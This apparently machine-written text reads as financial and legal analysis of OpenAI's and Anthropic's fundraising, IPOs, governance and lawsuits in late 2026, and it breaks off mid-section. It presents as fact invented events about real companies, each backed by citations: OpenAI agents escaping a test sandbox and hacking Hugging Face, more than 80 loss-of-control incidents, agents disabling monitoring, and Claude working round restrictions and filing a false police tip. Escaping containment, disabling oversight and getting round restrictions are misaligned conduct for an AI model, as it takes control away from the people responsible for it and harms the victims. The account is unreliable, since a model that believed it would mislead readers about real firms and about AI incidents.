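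They do affect the comparison of revenue, as Dina points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Raising OpenAI's $10 billion by the same proportion as in the September restatement gives $14 billion. Anthropic would still be ahead, but by about 20% rather than 70%.

The same adjustment makes OpenAI's valuation look less extravagant. At $1.25 trillion, investors were paying about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic was by then seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in its IPO. That was about 21 times Anthropic's annualized revenue. With OpenAI's revenue restated, its multiple falls to about 22. Investors were being asked to pay nearly the same price for a dollar of sales at either company, although Anthropic was roughly breaking even and OpenAI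 was spending more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

### Did Anthropic's IPO draw money away from OpenAI?

The two companies' news came so close together that the order is easy to lose.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | | Announces its draft S-1 |
| 29 September | Press reports put annualized revenue near $70bn | |
| 8 October | Corrected figure of about $50bn emerges | |
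| 24 October | Reports of a valuation cut from $1.4tn to $1.25tn | |
| 26 October | | Publishes its S-1 |
| 30 October | About $11bn committed; target cut to $20bn | |
| 2 November | | Publishes third-quarter accounts |
| 6 November | Reports that the first $11bn has been raised | |
| 10 November | Gives investors its third-quarter results | Sets a price range for its shares |

OpenAI made both cuts before Anthropic's shares began to trade on 18 November, so neither the money Anthropic raised nor the price its shares reached can have caused them. The valuation cut also came before the S-1, so it was not a response to Anthropic's published accounts. Some investors might still have known what to expect from leaks and private briefings, since several funds had reason to look at both companies.

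The expectation of a listing is a more plausible cause, but investors had known about Anthropic's plans since June, before OpenAI's round began, so it does not easily explain why OpenAI's target fell by $10 billion in the last week of October. Anthropic published its accounts on the Monday of that week, and AI shares fell sharply on the Friday. Investors who cut their commitments could have been reacting to either or both.

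Anthropic's plans help distinguish these explanations. If investors had moved their money from OpenAI to Anthropic, demand for Anthropic's shares should have held up. Instead, Anthropic either lowered its target or had never aimed as high as the press believed. In late October, the press reported that it might raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion or more. When Anthropic set its price range on 10 November, it planned to raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. That is 39% less than the highest figure in the press, while OpenAI had cut its target by a third. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI shares would produce this pattern.

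Anthropic's coming listing may still have made a shortfall worse by competing with OpenAI for money, even if it wasn't the main cause. Even the smaller IPO was three times the size of OpenAI's round, and it offered investors published accounts and shares they could sell. In a weak market, a fund that wanted only one new AI holding would have found Anthropic the easier choice.

Some investors were still willing to invest in OpenAI days before Anthropic's IPO. OpenAI had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That was $4 billion more than had been reported six days earlier, at the same valuation.

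## 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accused it of testing dangerous AI models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI had just raised $15 billion from private investors, and Anthropic's shares began trading two days after the lawsuit. The case stems from a cyberattack in July, and there is no sign that Anthropic's IPO influenced it. But OpenAI will have to explain the lawsuit to investors, along with its other problems, when it tries to go public.

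### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. AI agents running on those models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

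OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure but said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while it trains and experiments. This has a practical purpose, since a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks. Without those safeguards, however, the sandbox and the people watching it have to prevent any harm. Bonta alleges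 that both failed, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. This may be the most damaging fact in the case, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

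Some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial, although Bonta's statement makes them all sound like the Hugging Face attack, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). His office probably cannot tell how many were serious because, it says, OpenAI refused to give details and answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

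Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites two of OpenAI's recent publications. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other AI companies may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky, but withholding them from an attorney general has now proved risky too.

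No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The state makes them "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but has not yet proved.

### The two legal theories

Bonta's first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not they affect competition. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. "Unfair" is vaguer and gives judges more discretion. OpenAI's alleged false assurances about safety fit the ban on fraudulent practices, while its testing methods would have to count as unfair or unlawful. An attorney general can sue under this law without showing that the state lost any money.

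The other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The traditional examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone, because a factory that poisons a river is a nuisance even if its owner is honest about the pollution. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, the California Attorney General's Office objects that the public has to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

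The nuisance claim looks harder to win. The break-in was at one company, Hugging Face, and that is normally a private injury. Bonta needs to persuade a judge that the continuing risk to everyone with an internet connection is itself an interference with public rights. The complaint's long list of other incidents helps him.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

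### Is California singling out OpenAI?

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for finding and disclosing further incidents. He added that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. In the statement, he did not explain why OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents.

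Pusateri is right that other companies have the same problem. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case a Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

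Federal investigators are also treating it as a shared problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to both companies on 14 October, as Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

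Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued five AI companies in the same court, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups argue that certain kinds of AI development are unlawful in themselves, including recursive self-improvement and attempts to build superintelligence. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they rely partly on the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity.

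| | California | FTC | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Lawsuit, 16 November | Subpoenas, 14 October | Lawsuit, 12 November |
| Companies | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit |
| Main concern | Unsafe testing and misleading assurances | Possible harm to consumers | Development of the most advanced models |
| Aim | Changes in practice, penalties, surrender of profits | Evidence for a possible case | A halt to new models |

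The nonprofits' suit is probably less of a threat than Bonta's, though they ask for far more. Private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge to stop an entire industry, whereas Bonta wants changes at one company after an attack that the company admits.

California has sued only OpenAI over these incidents, though OpenAI is not the only company under scrutiny. The simplest explanation is that the Hugging Face attack was much larger than anything Anthropic has disclosed. Both companies are based in San Francisco, so location does not explain the difference.

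Bonta's office also spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to restructure. In October 2025 it secured concessions, including a promise that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Because Bonta announced that promise, he has good reason to act when the company appears to break it.

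Bonta may still sue other companies. When his office described the Hugging Face investigation in the autumn, it said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with California law.

### What the suit could cost OpenAI

The size of the penalties depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, or about $400,000 every four minutes. But if a judge found that OpenAI had deceived a million Californians and counted each person as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

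Forcing OpenAI to give up profits would be difficult because the company is losing money. The state would have to argue that particular products made money because OpenAI cut corners in testing, and then separate that money from the company's overall losses.

A court order could matter more than either. OpenAI has already said it is isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. An order to do those things would cost the company little extra, but a later lapse could put it in contempt of court. A stricter order, such as one requiring outside approval before each dangerous test, could delay new models.

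OpenAI's recent results give a rough idea of what a delay might cost. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, partly because of demand for newer models. If a delay kept revenue flat for a quarter in which it would otherwise have risen by the same amount, OpenAI would lose $3.3 billion in sales, more than a fifth of the money it had just raised. It would save some computing costs but would still have to make its long-term payments to suppliers.

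None of this is likely to happen quickly unless a judge grants a temporary order before trial. California's best-known public nuisance case, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million.

### What OpenAI would have to tell investors

OpenAI still plans to list, and it must describe the case in its S-1 to do so. US securities rules require an S-1 to disclose any lawsuit important enough to affect an investor's decision, along with the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. Companies may leave out suits that are mainly about damages if the amount is small compared with their current assets, but that exception would do little to help OpenAI because Bonta is mainly seeking court orders.

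A company's accounts also have to reflect lawsuits. If Harbour, the invented company from earlier, expected to lose a case and pay about $50 million, it would have to record that cost immediately. If a loss were only possible, it would describe the case in the notes to its accounts and give an estimate if it could. OpenAI would probably be in the second position for now and unable to give a reliable estimate.

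The incidents that OpenAI has not made public may be a bigger problem than the lawsuit. OpenAI can dispute how much it owes the attorney general, but if it leaves a serious incident out of its S-1, everyone who buys shares in the IPO could sue, and they wouldn't have to prove that the omission was deliberate. OpenAI may therefore have to disclose more in its S-1 than it has been willing to give Bonta.

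Even without California's suit, OpenAI would have had to write a long legal section. Florida sued the company and Altman in June, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. Boone reports that at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and vulnerable adults before California filed, and the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a school shooting.

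A company can go public despite legal trouble. Anthropic did so while the FTC was investigating it, and warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed, according to Curi. But Anthropic could also point to accounts that showed it was close to breaking even.

No investor or analyst appears to have publicly cited California's suit as a reason to avoid OpenAI or to value it lower. The suit cannot explain the October cuts to OpenAI's valuation and fundraising target, but it could have made investors more cautious about the remaining $5 billion OpenAI was hoping to raise.

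### The timing

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later, after receiving answers that he considered evasive. These events explain the timing of the suit without reference to Anthropic, and the news reports by Boone, Smalley and Xinhua on the suit don't mention Anthropic's IPO.

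A suit about AI agents escaping their developer's control would have been an odd way to help Anthropic, because it reminded people about to buy Anthropic's shares of a danger the company had recently found in its own models. Bonta's office could have known about the listing, though, because Anthropic had published its price range on 10 November.

Other government actions have fallen close to steps towards an IPO. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company published its S-1. In June, days after OpenAI announced its draft S-1, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. With so many investigations under way and two companies preparing to list, some of these dates were bound to fall close together.

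## 18 November to 1 December 2026: Anthropic lists, and what the listing gave it

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on the evening of 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The company received about $117 billion, nearly eight times what OpenAI had raised in its autumn round. Over the next two weeks the share price ranged from about $75 to $115.

### The terms

As of 10 November, Anthropic planned to raise around $61 billion. It sold more shares than that plan implied, at $83 each, above its range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). The public offering raised $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026) and broke the record of about $86 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

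Anthropic sold a third more stock by value than it had planned, which weakens the argument that OpenAI's round shrank because investors had become less keen on AI shares in general. It is now more plausible that some funds held back from OpenAI to leave room for Anthropic, although they could also have turned OpenAI down on its merits.

Anthropic sold a further $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies at the same $83 a share. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists the amounts.

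| Buyer | Paid | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0bn | Rents it computing capacity, resells Claude, sells competing models |
| Nvidia | $10.0bn | Makes AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5bn | Makes AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0bn | Leases it computing equipment |
| Micron | $1.0bn | Makes memory chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0bn | Rents it computing capacity, resells Claude |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5bn | Belongs to the company that manufactures most advanced chips |

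Reports give different totals because of the private sale, which brings the $81.3 billion to about $107 billion, or to $119.5 billion with the banks' extra shares. About $2 billion of the $119.5 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their own stock. After that and the banks' fee, Anthropic was left with the $117 billion.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google and AMD had earlier agreed to provide $12.5 billion of this money under certain conditions, so their purchases reduced what Anthropic could ask of them later. That leaves roughly $105 billion of new money. If Nvidia's purchase fulfils an agreement it made with Anthropic in 2025, as Cape Fear Advisors suspect, the figure is closer to $95 billion.

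Including the extra shares, Anthropic sold 1.44 billion shares publicly and privately. That is 10.8% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing, or 7.9% of the roughly 18.3 billion on a fully diluted count. Amazon's convertible notes account for about 1.5 billion of the difference between the two counts, and much of the rest belongs to staff. Dividing $107 billion by the fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion gives a lower estimate of the stake sold, about 7%.

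In August, Anthropic's backers had talked of a $2 trillion valuation. The final price valued the company at a quarter less than that, but about 55% more than its $965 billion valuation in the May round.

### Two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and closed their first day at $97.17. The later prices in the table come from Zinner (20 November), Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) (24 November), and Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) (1 December). The 30 November closing price is an estimate from the next morning's trading.

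| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer) | $83 | | $1.5tn |
| 19 November (open) | $111.50 | +34% | $2.0tn |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | +17% | $1.8tn |
| 20 November (close) | $88.91 | +7% | $1.6tn |
| 24 November (low) | $75.61 | −9% | $1.4tn |
| 24 November (close) | $81.91 | −1% | $1.5tn |
| 30 November (close) | about $105.60 | +27% | $1.9tn |
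| 1 December | above $110 | over +32% | $2.0tn |

If Anthropic had sold its shares at the first day's closing price, it would have raised about $15.6 billion more, slightly more than OpenAI had raised in its entire round. But four trading days later, the shares were below their offer price. SpaceX's shares had taken about five weeks to fall below theirs.

Anthropic listed at about $1.1 trillion, going by the number of shares in existence in late November, rather than the supposed $1.5 trillion. Headlines on 24 November reported that its value had briefly fallen below $1 trillion with its shares down 9%, but a 9% fall from $1.5 trillion would have left it well above that. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gives the low as $999.5 billion, which matches the share count.

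### How much of the movement was the market?

Anthropic listed in a bad month for technology shares. The Nasdaq lost all its 2026 gains in November, and investors worried that the midterm elections would lead to tighter regulation. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, connects the fall in Anthropic's shares to a broader sell-off and to doubts about AI valuations and infrastructure spending.

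But many of these worries predated the listing. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, described fears of an AI bubble and volatile technology shares on the evening Anthropic priced its offering above the range. Anthropic's shares also missed a rally in AI shares on 23 November, according to Faisal, then fell 6.5% the next day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for that day's fall. The market probably made the fall worse, but the shares had already been falling from a very high opening price.

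The recovery had more to do with Anthropic itself. Its shares rose about 11% on 27 November and 15.86% on 30 November, when the Nasdaq rose only 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, the market would explain only about three percentage points of the gain on 30 November.

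The clearest cause was Anthropic's entry into an MSCI large-company index, because the many investment funds that copy MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares regardless of price. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also mentions buy recommendations from three brokers, a new safety framework from Amodei and the company's work on encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Pejic credits the index and news that Anthropic's models might have broken some of the standards for such encryption. Nobody can say how many of the sixteen points came from each of these.

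A small supply of tradable shares made all these movements larger. The public offering covered only 8.4% of Anthropic's existing shares, and many other holders could not yet sell. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that up to another 303 million restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December. That is more than a quarter of the number sold in the IPO, so the price on 1 December was a provisional measure of the company's value.

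### What Anthropic gained

The most obvious gain is the $117 billion in cash. Anthropic could already pay its suppliers for the next year, so the new money will help with later bills. But it covers only 13% of the roughly $900 billion Anthropic has promised to pay, so the company will need either much larger profits or more investors.

The money can also replace expensive loans, since Anthropic never has to repay its shareholders. Broadcom has offered to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which builds up until Anthropic repays the loan (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a $10 billion loan grows to $15.4 billion in five years.

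A listed company can raise more money by selling new shares whenever its share price is high. The carmaker Tesla did this three times in 2020, raising about $12 billion as its shares soared. A private company has to negotiate each round with a small group of investors, as OpenAI had been doing since the autumn. But a listed company's advantage shrinks if its share price falls, because it cannot hide the low price by offering new investors special terms.

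Listed shares are also useful for buying other companies. Facebook listed in 2012 and two years later bought WhatsApp for $19 billion, mostly in shares. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that Anthropic could buy software companies, build Claude into their products and block rival models. OpenAI can also pay in shares, as it did in 2025 when it bought io, the designer Jony Ive's device company, for about $6.5 billion. But the owners of a company it wants to buy must accept OpenAI's own valuation of the shares, and may have to wait years to sell them.

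Once the restrictions end, Anthropic's staff can sell their shares on any trading day, whereas OpenAI's must wait for the company to arrange a sale. This could help Anthropic recruit, although the shares of a researcher who joins when the price is $110 can also fall to $75.

Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which would add index funds as steady buyers of its shares. These funds may buy roughly $6 billion worth, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). The money would go to the sellers, so Anthropic would benefit only if the purchases raised its share price.

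### What Anthropic gave up

Competitors can now read much that Anthropic used to keep private, including what it owes each large supplier and how much it depends on them. For example, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI can use such figures to decide where to cut prices.

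Anthropic must now publish results every quarter, and a weak quarter will have immediate consequences. Forrester expects the company to have to choose between spending on research, perhaps at a loss, and giving public investors the results they want.

Research on other companies offers some support for that concern. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and withdrew. Because weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, he used movements in the Nasdaq just after each filing, which affect whether a company goes ahead but have little to do with its research. Going public reduced the quality of a company's own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by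 hiring new inventors and buying technology from others. Patents are a poor measure of an AI laboratory's work, but the departure of newly rich researchers is an obvious risk for Anthropic.

Anthropic's new shareholders can also sue if its S-1 proves misleading. Facebook paid $35 million in 2018 to settle such claims after its shares fell far below their offer price in 2012. The law measures losses from no higher than the offer price, so a buyer who still holds Anthropic's shares has little to claim while they trade above the $83 offer price. At the closing price on 24 November, all the buyers together could have claimed at most about $1.2 billion.

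Anthropic has tried to protect itself with unusually frank warnings. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warns that its models may conceal their aims, that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If a Claude model escapes control and investors lose money, they will find it hard to argue that Anthropic hid the danger.

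### What happens to rivals when a company lists

Finance researchers usually study an IPO's effect on competitors by taking the change in the competitors' share prices around the IPO date and subtracting the change expected from the market's overall movement. If the market rises 1% and the competitors' shares fall 0.5%, the simplest version of this calculation gives an abnormal return of −1.5%.

*The New Game in Town*, by Hung-Chia Hsu, Adam Reed and Jörg Rocholl (Journal of Finance, 2010), examined how competitors fared after completed and withdrawn IPOs. Competitors' shares fell when an IPO went ahead and rose when a company withdrew one. Their operating performance also deteriorated significantly after a successful IPO. That is harder to explain if their shares fell only because investors, knowing that owners like to sell when prices are high, took the IPO as a sign that shares across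 the industry were overpriced.

Hsu, Reed and Rocholl identify three advantages for a newly listed company: easier access to money, an implicit endorsement from the banks that sell its shares, and its accumulated knowledge. Differences in these advantages helped explain which competitors did worst and which survived.

Other evidence is mixed. *Does an Industry Effect Exist for Initial Public Offerings?* (Aigbe Akhigbe, Stephen Borde and Ann Marie Whyte, 2003) found no significant average effect on competitors, and concluded that two opposite effects were cancelling out. The first IPO after a quiet period tended to raise competitors' share prices, apparently because it was good news about the industry. Technology IPOs and large IPOs in competitive industries tended to lower them. Anthropic's was a very large technology IPO, but it was also the first by an American company whose whole business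 is frontier AI, so this research does not clearly predict its effect.

These findings may not fully apply to OpenAI, because the competitors in the studies were already listed and could raise money on the stock market themselves. OpenAI cannot, so easier access to money should give Anthropic a larger advantage over OpenAI than over a listed competitor. But Anthropic already had $131 billion before its IPO, so another $117 billion helped it less than it would have helped a company short of money. Anthropic also had little need for a bank's endorsement.

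OpenAI has no daily share price to measure, and the share prices of its listed competitors are poor substitutes. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it gains from a successful IPO even if it loses customers to Claude. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

*IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, by Thomas Chemmanur and Jie He (2011), presents a mathematical model of two competing companies. In the model, going public lets a company raise money cheaply and take market share from a competitor that stays private. Even a company with enough cash for its plans may therefore list, for fear that its competitor will list first. This fits Anthropic fairly well. The model also predicts that companies listing later in a wave of IPOs will be less productive and less profitable than those listing early, and Chemmanur and He found support for this in IPO data.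 This is a tendency among many companies, though, and OpenAI's delay had its own causes.

### Can shareholders push Anthropic to race?

Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to build more powerful models faster could do little by voting. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the S-1's warning that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The seven co-founders' special share outvotes all the others on general matters. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, which would give outside shareholders influence. The special share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

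Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has general voting rights. The seven companies that bought shares privately don't have them either.

The founders do not choose the whole board, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the main say over four of the seven directors. The trust's four current trustees include its chair, Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The trustees appoint their own successors. But Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust freely picks only three directors. For the fourth, who could break a tie, it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

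Anthropic's legal form lets the board put safety before profit but does not require it to. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The S-1 does not rank these three, so the board could defend either delaying a profitable model for safety reasons or releasing it because it judged the risk acceptable.

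Listing has made that duty slightly easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its obligations, and they normally need to own 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, this lowered the holding needed to sue Anthropic from about $22 billion to $2 million. A shareholder worried about safety could use this rule as easily as one who wanted more profit, although courts rarely overrule directors who have made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

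A low share price can also put pressure on Anthropic, because it makes staff poorer and means the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $26 billion at $110 a share, although all have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares.

It is less clear whether this pressure would speed Anthropic up or slow it down. Frontier development requires enormous spending, and investors who sold AI shares in November were partly worried that companies were spending too much. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found that listed American companies invested substantially less than similar private ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to profits. On that evidence, shareholders might slow Anthropic down. But *Strategic IPOs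 and Product Market Competition* (Chod and Lyandres, 2011) argues that a listed company can compete more aggressively than one whose owners have most of their wealth in it, because shareholders who spread their money over many companies can tolerate large risks in any one of them. That contrast may not fit OpenAI, whose largest investors also own a great deal else. Neither paper covers risks that diversification cannot reduce, such as an AI catastrophe that harms every company in the portfolio.

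Suppliers have more direct influence. Google has no vote, but according to Rijo it could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which would have rewarded Anthropic for growing quickly. The listing probably weakened that influence. Google's purchase reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion, and with $117 billion in new cash, Anthropic can more easily do without the rest.

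Critics doubt that formal control will hold once safety becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit conflicts with profit, and wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, noted that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors. He also thought that investors' questions would bring out more information about the company, and that this disclosure might restrain it as much as its formal structure does.

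Other critics see the weakness inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and that the trust looks devoted to good governance rather than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and finds no clear rule for when the company would stop developing more powerful models.

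OpenAI's history suggests that employees could matter more than outside shareholders. In November 2023, its non-profit board dismissed Altman. The board had full legal authority, and investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, at a time when a pending share sale would have let them cash out at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law School paper arguing that those directors had harmed both investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. If Anthropic's trust ever tried to stop a profitable model, it would face thousands of employees with publicly traded shares whose price they could check at any time.

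## 22 November 2026: research chiefs at OpenAI and Meta call for limits on AI development

On 22 November 2026, three days after Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked rival companies to agree on limits for their most powerful models. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, called for limits the same day. Pachocki had been calling for slowdowns since early September, though the timing of the November calls looks convenient because Anthropic had just gained $117 billion that it could spend on building stronger models. His main worry in September was that companies were losing the ability to monitor the AI they build.

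### What Pachocki proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not pass a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible condition for passing a limit, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Companies would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims.

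Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, and these may be the hardest things to agree on. Companies would give up nothing by accepting a limit that none of them was close to reaching, but a developer whose unreleased model had already passed the limit would have to stop at once.

OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its own models, going back to GPT-3.5 from 2022. Pachocki admitted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Stanciuc reports that Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes remarks in which Altman also linked the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary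 commitments from September in which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards.

### How perplexity works

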